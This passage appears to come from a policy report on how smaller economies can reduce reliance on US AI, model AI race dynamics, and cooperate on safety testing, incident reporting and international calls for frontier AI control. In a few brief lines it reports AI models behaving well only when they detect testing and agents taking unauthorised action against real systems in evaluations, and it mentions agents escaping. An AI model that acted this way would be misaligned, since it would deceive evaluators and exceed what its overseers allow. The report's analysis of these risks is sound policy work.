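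None of this replaces an American supplier, because the supercomputers run largely on American chips and Cohere's models are below the frontier. But it could keep a less capable service running if a hosted American model became unavailable again, which may be most of what matters to a tax office or a hospital.

### Whether pooled buying can work

Public bodies in the EU spend roughly €2.5 trillion a year. If they spent 1% of that on AI jointly, under common terms, the total would be about €25 billion a year, more than twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories over their whole life. Buyers on that scale could require suppliers to give notice before ending a service, or to lodge a copy of the model with a trusted third party in case the supplier had to stop providing it. Joint contracts could also give Mistral, Cohere or a Japanese developer a steady income, especially in the critical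 services where Brookings thinks price matters least.

Joint purchasing puts pressure on companies, but the June order came from a government, and Anthropic lost access to its foreign customers against its will. There is no sign that allied protests shortened the ban, which ended when the company and the Commerce Department reached an agreement. Joint purchasing is more likely to give members a fallback than to change a US government decision.

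The members also have to stay together, and one might leave for a better offer. Suppose, for illustration, that five countries would each gain 10 from a joint system that fails if any of them leaves. Washington could break it by offering one country 11, even though the five together would have gained 50. If the system could survive with three members, Washington would have to win over three countries. A loose arrangement that tolerates departures is therefore harder to break than an ambitious one that needs every member.

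Brookings proposes a European bond to help pay for a joint effort, but member states must approve the EU's long-term budget unanimously, and the EU begins repaying the debt from its pandemic recovery fund in 2028. France and Germany have objected even to "associate member", von der Leyen's name for Canada's new status. France also wants strict "Made in Europe" rules for defence purchasing, which could exclude Canadian companies, while Germany favours letting more of them in.

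The other risk is retaliation, which Canada is badly placed to bear because the United States took 71.7% of its goods exports in 2025. President Trump has suggested that Canada's closer relationship with the EU could be a "hostile act" and threatened tariffs on Europe if he considered it unfriendly. On the day of the Montreal meeting, the White House said only that its trade officials had been talking to their Canadian counterparts. Tariffs would hurt carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI, and their complaints could end a coalition sooner than a dispute over computers would. Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations sees "no magic shortcut" to reducing reliance on America, partly because the United States might retaliate, but thinks Europe and Canada now have the political support for a much bigger step than before.

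A coalition makes most sense in areas where members can start small and Washington has least reason to object, such as shared testing, standard contract terms and reserve computing for public services. Canadian MPs will have an early say on how far the coalition goes, because Carney has promised them a vote on any enhanced partnership with the EU.

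## What unequal strategies do to race dynamics

Governments that build their own AI to depend less on the United States and China may also change the contest between those two, by adding a competitor, strengthening one side or making the rivalry more hostile. Economists and political scientists have studied how such changes affect safety, mostly with small mathematical models. The models leave out a great deal, but they help to show which kinds of competition push rivals to cut precautions and which do not.

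### A model of racing teams

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

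Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability *s*, the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

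The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes full precautions, regardless of either team's skill. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution adds one point to a capability that may be as high as 10, so few teams gain much by it.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose the teams do not know even their own capabilities, perhaps because nobody can tell which research methods will work. They are all in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. To find the level at which no team gains by changing its choice alone, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*:

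- Its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing (1 − *e*) × *s*, so each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. The gain is *d* × *s* × *e*/μ.
- In the cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by *d*. These cases have probability 1/*n*, so the loss is *d*/*n*.

Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and four teams choose 0.25, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. A team's precautions matter only if it wins. The more rivals it has, the less likely that is, and the less it loses by being careless.

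### When everyone knows who is ahead

If every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the two strongest teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. Losing is worth at least as much as winning when *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, and the runner-up will then hold back. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

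With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.4. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth 0.2, the same as losing (half of 0.4), so the runner-up has no reason to make the cut. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and with a lead of 0.5, the leader can take every precaution.

Armstrong and his colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 1:

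| | Two teams, μ = 1 | Four teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Four teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 50% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| Each team knows its own | 67% | 80% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone knows all of them | 67% | 80% | 42% | 61% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', which surprised the researchers. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. When enmity is lower, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest.

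Adding teams does not always increase the danger either. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 3.1% with four.

### What smaller economies change

A country that specialises without building a frontier model leaves *n*, the number of competitors, unchanged. For example, the Netherlands can sell lithography machines and Britain can test models without adding a competitor to OpenAI or DeepSeek.

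A new national frontier programme raises *n* only if it has a real chance of winning. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, adding a third contender to a race between two lowers each one's safety level from 0.5 to 0.33. If everyone knows who is ahead, a programme far behind the leaders changes nothing. South Korea's models are in this position, and Japan's Noetra probably will be too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence. Counting all 72 as teams would lower the safety level to about 0.01, which is a good reason to count only the contenders.

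The joint frontier project that some researchers want middle powers to fund would affect the race more seriously, because it is meant to compete with the leaders. If it came second, it would shorten the leader's lead. In the model, the average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), so when μ is 1 it is a third with two teams and a quarter with three. Pooling would at least add one team instead of several. Joining an existing developer would add none, but the members would have to depend on it.

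A shrinking gap between the United States and China also lowers safety in this model, provided that China is the leader's nearest rival. In practice the teams are companies, and the nearest rival is often another American one. Armstrong and his colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also works if enmity varies. The leader then has to stay within the lowest safety limit that any rival imposes. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.8. The American rival would limit the leader to a safety level of 0.5 and the Chinese rival to 0.25, so a more distant rival can matter more if it is more hostile.

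Under the same formula, export controls could raise or lower the leader's safety level. They are meant to lengthen the American lead, but they may also increase enmity. If the lead rose from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.9 (invented figures), the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. Suppliers that sell to only one bloc could have the same mixed effect. Nobody has measured these quantities for real countries, so the model can show the direction of each effect but not which is larger.

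There is little formal work on smaller economies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race with two identical players and lists the absence of companies and smaller states among its limitations. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, come closer with a diagram of what leads a country to seek control of its own AI. In one loop, a government sets off an arms race when it starts to compare its AI strength with an adversary's. They also propose measuring national AI power partly by counting frontier models, much as air forces compare generations of fighter aircraft. A government that adopted this measure would have a reason to start its own frontier programme, whether or not the country needed one. The diagram contains hypotheses but no data, so it cannot show how often this would happen.

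### Luck, secrecy and the chance to respond

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They modelled two states and gave each a chance of winning that depends on the difference between their scores, *d*, and on a number *m* that they call decisiveness:

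chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

If a state's score is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows very large, the state with the better score wins every time, as in the older model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in precautions gives a larger increase in the chance of victory. Luck also changes how information affects the danger. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and his colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. To show how ignorance of a rival's weakness can drive a race, they cite Albert Einstein's remark, published in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany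 would fail to build one.

They also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, since each side relies partly on the other's precautions but is slowed by its own. A national programme with no hope of winning would still add to the danger if its models were powerful enough to do harm and its developer guarded them badly.

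Teams in these models choose their precautions once, whereas real developers release models every few months and can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research.

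Suppose that profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced and by 5% if both kept pace with safety research, and that the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times a year's current profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + 0.10), or about 6.7 times, if it brings a constant 10% yearly risk of disaster, and 14.3 times if the risk is 2%. The two strategies are worth the same at a yearly risk of 5%, which equals the growth that the firms give up by pacing.

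Two firms may fail to pace even when pacing is better for both. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study outcomes in which firms respond to current capabilities and not to past behaviour. They show that among these outcomes, only racing is stable when risk is low, and only pacing when risk is high. At intermediate risk either can be stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

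Fudenberg and Koh's result on secrecy conflicts with the older model. If a firm can hide new capabilities until release, it can build a large lead before its rival responds, so it gains more from cheating and pacing is harder to sustain. Openness helps because firms can react to what they see. Such reactions fit today's AI industry better than a single secret choice does, although developers keep their strongest models private for a time. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies and say only that their results might apply to the United States and China.

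### When stopping is in a country's own interest

Opponents of a pause often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would prefer to stop together. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a simple version in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down to work on safety therefore always becomes less secure, so both sides cut safety to the minimum. The justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control over AI a future one. But the formula for security has no term for a disaster, and the result follows almost directly from that omission.

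*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the risk of disaster again and argues that a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, can serve a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause until their system is safe. A state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of disaster. Pausing lowers a state's chance of winning but doesn't eliminate it. The result depends mainly on how bad a loss of control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster could be no worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity, but in this one it can be many times worse.

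Their formulas give the thresholds below for a winner-take-all race with a fairly predictable outcome. In the right-hand column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice.

| Harm from losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | Equal rivals | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4–1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
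| 1.6–3.6 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3.6–8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| Over 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

A clear leader is more willing to pause, because it would still win 62% of the time if the laggard kept racing, compared with only 18% for an equal rival that paused alone. But a laggard is harder to persuade to pause than an equal rival. In the third row, equal rivals who trusted each other could both stop, while a laggard would use the leader's pause to catch up.

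The thresholds depend on the assumption that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control, which Roussel and his colleagues base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5%, equal rivals could agree to stop only if losing control were at least 2.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, compared with 1.6 times at 15%. Their model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although they note that a government facing an election may care more about the next few years.

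They conclude that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people think, because public and official concern has been rising. Their political evidence is selective and includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The logic is sound, but it shows only that a pause could be rational for governments that fear a loss of control enough, not that today's governments do.

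### Rivalry as an argument for lighter rules

Politicians and companies use foreign competition to argue against rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind this argument, that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the provision warned that China would win without it, but it did not become law. Senator Ted Cruz said that year that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

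Companies have made similar arguments. In submissions to the government in March 2025, OpenAI warned that state laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership instead, while Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. A month earlier, Google had dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons and said that democracies should lead in AI. This shows that rivalry can make a promise easier to abandon, but not that Google tests its models less carefully, since the pledge was about what Google would build and for whom.

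China has loosened some rules too. Its 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required every service to get a licence before release. The final version dropped this requirement and another that outputs always be true, but kept political content rules and security assessments. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Abiri accepts that Beijing officials' motives are hard to establish, because they do not debate rules in public.

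This record shows that rivalry is used to argue for weaker rules, but it is harder to know how much the argument matters. Companies often oppose regulation even when they have no foreign competitors, and talk of China may only make their case sound more patriotic. The argument also does not always succeed, since California passed its frontier AI law in 2025. The speeches and submissions that Abiri collects contain little about precautions inside companies, such as how long they test a model before release.

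Abiri's main objection is that a country gains very little from the sacrifice. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and asks why a country would give up lasting protections for such a short lead. Estimates in months show a steadier gap, but they also fit his argument, because the gap is less than a year and deregulation has not visibly lengthened it. His claim that good rules can speed up innovation is weaker, since much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules.

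### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

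Amodei had told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries. The two positions are compatible if he objects only to slowing down alone. Firms would behave the same way in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each would pace if it expected the others to. But a chief executive risks very little by supporting a slowdown that depends on everyone else, and critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies.

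American officials who oppose slowing down have a stronger objection, which the same model supports. In the pacing outcome, the leader waits while a firm that is behind races to catch up. If the United States and China behaved this way, the American lead would disappear. The companies' profits would be safer, but a government that values the lead for its own sake would reject the deal. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

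### Whether a large lead makes caution affordable

Some people who worry about losing control of AI think this is a reason to race. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of that lead to work on safety when the most dangerous systems arrived, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. In both Armstrong's and Roussel's models, a larger lead does make the leader more careful.

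Other models are less encouraging. According to Emery-Xu and his colleagues, Stafford and colleagues found that a larger gap reduces risk when rivals are only mildly hostile but increases it when hostility is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard waits to catch up before using one. A large lead is therefore safest over a rival that is weak or not very hostile. China may not fit that description, since it is capable and American officials who favour racing usually call it hostile.

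Rendall and his colleagues raise political objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. It requires China to accept American superiority without attacking first, though they find it hard to imagine two nuclear powers going to war over data centres. It also requires Washington to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States, the danger Aschenbrenner feared from China.

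No single company controls the American lead. If Anthropic stopped for three months to work on safety, it would fall behind OpenAI and Google long before it fell behind DeepSeek. American companies could use the national lead for safety work only if they all slowed down together or their government made them. The lead is also short, perhaps seven or eight months. Most of the past evidence is discouraging, because the United States has been ahead since 2023 and its federal government used part of that time to remove safety rules.

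### Whether "race" is the right word

Many scholars think the word "race" misdescribes what countries are doing. Rendall and his colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They point out that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. They compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups that stood to gain from a contest exaggerated the foreign threat.

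This evidence is mostly about public behaviour, and China could hide a secret programme. Some Chinese companies also say they want superintelligence. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to work towards it, with investments of more than $53 billion. Chinese leaders use competitive language as well. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. But wanting to be strong in a technology is different from believing that whoever reaches superintelligence first will dominate the world, a belief much more common in Washington.

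Even people who accept that there is an AI race disagree about what winning it would mean. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, describes three possible prizes, each with different consequences for smaller economies. If the prize is military, the leaders will share their best models only with a few trusted allies. If it is economic, they will want to sell as much AI as they can, and a middle power mainly needs enough income to buy it. If it is influence, they will trade access for loyalty. In 2025 Leicht thought that the American and Chinese governments were still undecided, and American policy has since shown signs of all three. Washington has shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models, promoted exports of American AI and tried to make partners choose sides.

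The word "race" fits smaller economies' strategies worst. A race has a finish line, after which the loser's efforts are wasted. If Japan loses robot sales to China one year, it can win them back the next, and Singapore's language model is useful no matter who has the best one. Smaller economies still compete in their specialities, but falling behind in an ordinary market rarely tempts anyone to take risks that could cause a global disaster.

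For the companies at the frontier, "race" is accurate to the extent that being first brings a lasting advantage. Roussel and his colleagues model this advantage as a number between 0 and 1. If it falls from 1 to 0.7, equal rivals can agree to stop when losing control is only 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, instead of 1.6 times. Open-weight models that arrive a few months behind the leaders should reduce the advantage, though an AI that could speed up its own development might make it much larger.

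Believing in a race can also help to start one. Rendall and his colleagues warn that China may feel forced to compete for superintelligence if American leaders keep insisting that a race is under way. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. A cautious official in Beijing would have had to plan for the possibility that the US government would act on that recommendation.

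## What specialists can contribute to cooperation on safety

Officials in Washington and Beijing cannot see inside each other's laboratories, which makes it easy for each side to assume that the other is racing. Smaller economies can do some of the work that any safety agreement would need, though they cannot end the rivalry. There are five main tasks: shared science, joint testing, incident reporting, common rules, and verification that the parties are keeping the agreement. Smaller economies have done the most on science and testing, where they need the least permission from the countries that host frontier developers.

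### Shared science

The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt to give governments a shared understanding of what AI can do, without which they will disagree about how to control it. It grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of 2023. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal chairs it, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the staff. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers, as did the EU and the UN.

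The International AI Safety Report summarises research and leaves policy recommendations to others. Its second edition, from February 2026, warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so a model might behave well only during tests. The American government did not endorse that edition. The series also provides a shared vocabulary. Schwab and colleagues, for example, relied partly on it to define "loss of control" when they compared national rules.

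The UN has since set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to work with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

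Almost any country with good universities can contribute to cooperation on safety. Canada's research gives it little bargaining power because anyone can use it, but that openness is an advantage for shared science. Limited access restricts what outside scientists can contribute, because they mostly study models that are already on the market and developers know more than they publish.

### Joint testing

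At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", as do the names the UK and US institutes adopted earlier that year. China has a comparable body but was not a founding member.

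The network has run three joint exercises:

- **A pilot in 2024.** The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, false statements about a given text, and performance in several languages. Seemingly minor differences in method changed the scores.
- **Languages, in 2025.** Singapore led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. How well the safeguards held up depended on the language and the type of harm. Using another AI model to grade the answers was also less reliable in some languages, so people had to check them.
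- **Agents, also in 2025.** Singapore led work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led work on cyberattacks. The participants were mainly trying to learn how to test agents consistently.

These results are mostly about testing methods, which matter for international agreements. Suppose a treaty restricted any model that could complete a certain cyberattack more than half the time. If a model succeeds in 10% of single attempts, an institute that allows one attempt would record 10%, while an institute that allows ten and counts any success would record about 65%, if the attempts are independent. Their governments would then disagree about whether the treaty applied, although both institutes had tested honestly.

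The language exercise also drew on skills that no single rich country has. Kenya could judge answers in Kiswahili, and Singapore in several Asian languages. But the first two exercises used open-weight models, which members could test without permission. The network has no right of its own to test unreleased models, and members that want early access have to arrange it with the developers, as AISI does.

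### Incident reporting

The public AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but such collections miss incidents that nobody makes public. Schwab and colleagues note that AISI alone recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people in ten of its evaluation runs.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed a small international trial for sharing AI incident reports securely. In The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, he compares incident reporting to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. In the United States, pilots have sent such reports to the space agency NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator usually does not penalise those who report an unintentional mistake. NASA can run this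 system because it does not license or punish pilots.

A country without a frontier developer could do the same for AI, since it would have no company that could gain from rivals' secrets. Wong also wants reports from the governments and businesses that use frontier models. Singapore or Norway could collect these from its banks and hospitals without waiting for OpenAI or DeepSeek to agree.

So far this is only a proposal. The EU and California already require developers to report serious incidents, but Schwab and colleagues cite research finding that neither law requires them to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. A developer could therefore keep a near miss in its own test environment secret.

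### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Most of this cooperation began at a series of summits, whose membership changed along with their subject.

| | What participants agreed | United States, China and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on frontier AI risks, signed by 28 countries and the EU | All signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | The network of institutes, safety promises by 16 companies, and a ministers' statement signed by 27 countries and the EU | China did not sign the ministers' statement |
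| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, backed by about 60 countries and organisations | China signed; the United States and UK refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A voluntary declaration centred on access to AI and its benefits, backed by about 90 countries and organisations | All signed |

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris for almost opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. In New Delhi all three signed again, but by then the declaration placed very few demands on frontier developers.

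The Seoul summit produced the most specific results. The 16 companies, which included China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would manage severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. No government gained the power to enforce these promises. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

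### Common rules in twenty jurisdictions

The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. It covers AI systems in general and puts no specific duties on developers of general-purpose models. Common rules for these models would have to come mainly from national law, which Schwab and colleagues mapped in June and July 2026.

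Five researchers searched for laws, guidance, strategies and bills in 20 middle powers. They kept 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with risks particular to it. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing risks to whole sectors or societies, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence to distinguish real gaps from missing data. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

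Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no country outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. South Korea comes closest, with a law that requires AI companies to assess and manage risks. Japan and Kenya have economy-wide provisions in all four areas but no binding law in any of them. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions that require someone to assess a large-scale risk also require the result to go to a named authority. Almost all public bodies that evaluate AI lack the power to act on what they find.

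The EU does well partly because the researchers built their categories from the EU's AI Act and similar documents. They also left out defence and voluntary company promises, and they studied what the documents require, not what companies and regulators do. A country whose companies follow official guidance closely, as Japan's often do, may be better protected than the count indicates. These limits do not affect the main finding, which is about what the law says.

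Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments could close many of these gaps at home without waiting for a treaty. Even before countries agree on which capabilities to ban, a parliament can require incident reports or give its testing body the right to demand documents.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal. The official text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

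- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

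Published counts of the signatories differ. The official list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. The other countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, either because another had joined or because Finland was counted twice. The Independent Singapore reports that nine more countries signed soon afterwards.

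The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not among the call's signatories on 22 September. Britain's absence stands out because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly the same month that he would lead work on a global AI agreement. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) describes the call as a promising sign that middle powers are building ways to coordinate, and urges Britain to help lead the effort.

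Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and makes no test compulsory. The signatories' own laws also require less than they ask of others. Schwab and colleagues studied six of the non-EU countries that signed at the launch and found that none legally requires developers to evaluate their models. South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy in April, had no relevant provision.

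Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online follow-up meeting on 28 October. According to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, Støre said there was a consensus that governments could not ignore the warnings about AI, and experts from interested countries are to study safety measures and possible international mechanisms. At the meeting, Wong raised his reporting pilot, the most practical idea to come out of the initiative so far.

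### The Paris Call and the EU ministers

France instead involved companies. President Macron hosted an online meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call, which is on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) page. Governments, researchers and developers promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with ten companies that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and be able to shut down systems that go wrong.

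Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Burnham and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the meeting, but neither of their countries is on BetaKit's list. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that Takaichi wanted more exchanges on assessing risks and stressed that states could oversee models in different ways. The announcement had no timetable or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA thought the call was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Its advantage over the Nordic appeal is that several of the developers whose behaviour it describes have accepted it.

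EU digital ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels on 1 December, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for slower AI development. Anthropic had also announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wanted the EU to take a common position and promote an international agreement, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. France's Anne Le Hénanff thought Europe should play an important part in creating a framework, even if other regions considered AI safety their own affair.

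The other ministers' priorities varied. Poland's Dariusz Standerski emphasised investment and automated defences against cyberattacks, while Germany's Karsten Wildberger said that Europe needed to catch up in developing advanced models (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). A European frontier programme would give the EU more influence over an agreement, but it would also add a competitor to the race that the agreement is meant to slow.

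Hungary has the most detailed plan. It wants independent evaluators placed inside frontier laboratories, and a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that Tanács considers voluntary pledges insufficient and that the proposed Frontier AI Safety Team would be able to slow or stop development. Finland and Estonia have made the less ambitious request for an EU plan for responding to serious incidents and an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. The EU could set up both by itself, but Hungary's plan would require evaluators to enter laboratories in California.

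### The American and Chinese dialogue

The United States and China also talk to each other directly. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should make any decision to launch nuclear weapons. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing's statement called these talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

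Such a channel lets one government warn the other that an agent has escaped or that an attack was an accident. A warning could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but the channel does not limit what either country's developers may train. The two presidents met again on friendly terms in November, days after the new American rule on foreign data centres, so the chip dispute had not ended contact between them.

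Other countries have no seat in these talks, but they can prepare things that the two governments may later want to use, such as a tested format for incident reports. A common format is easier to accept if neither Washington nor Beijing designed it.

### Verifying an agreement

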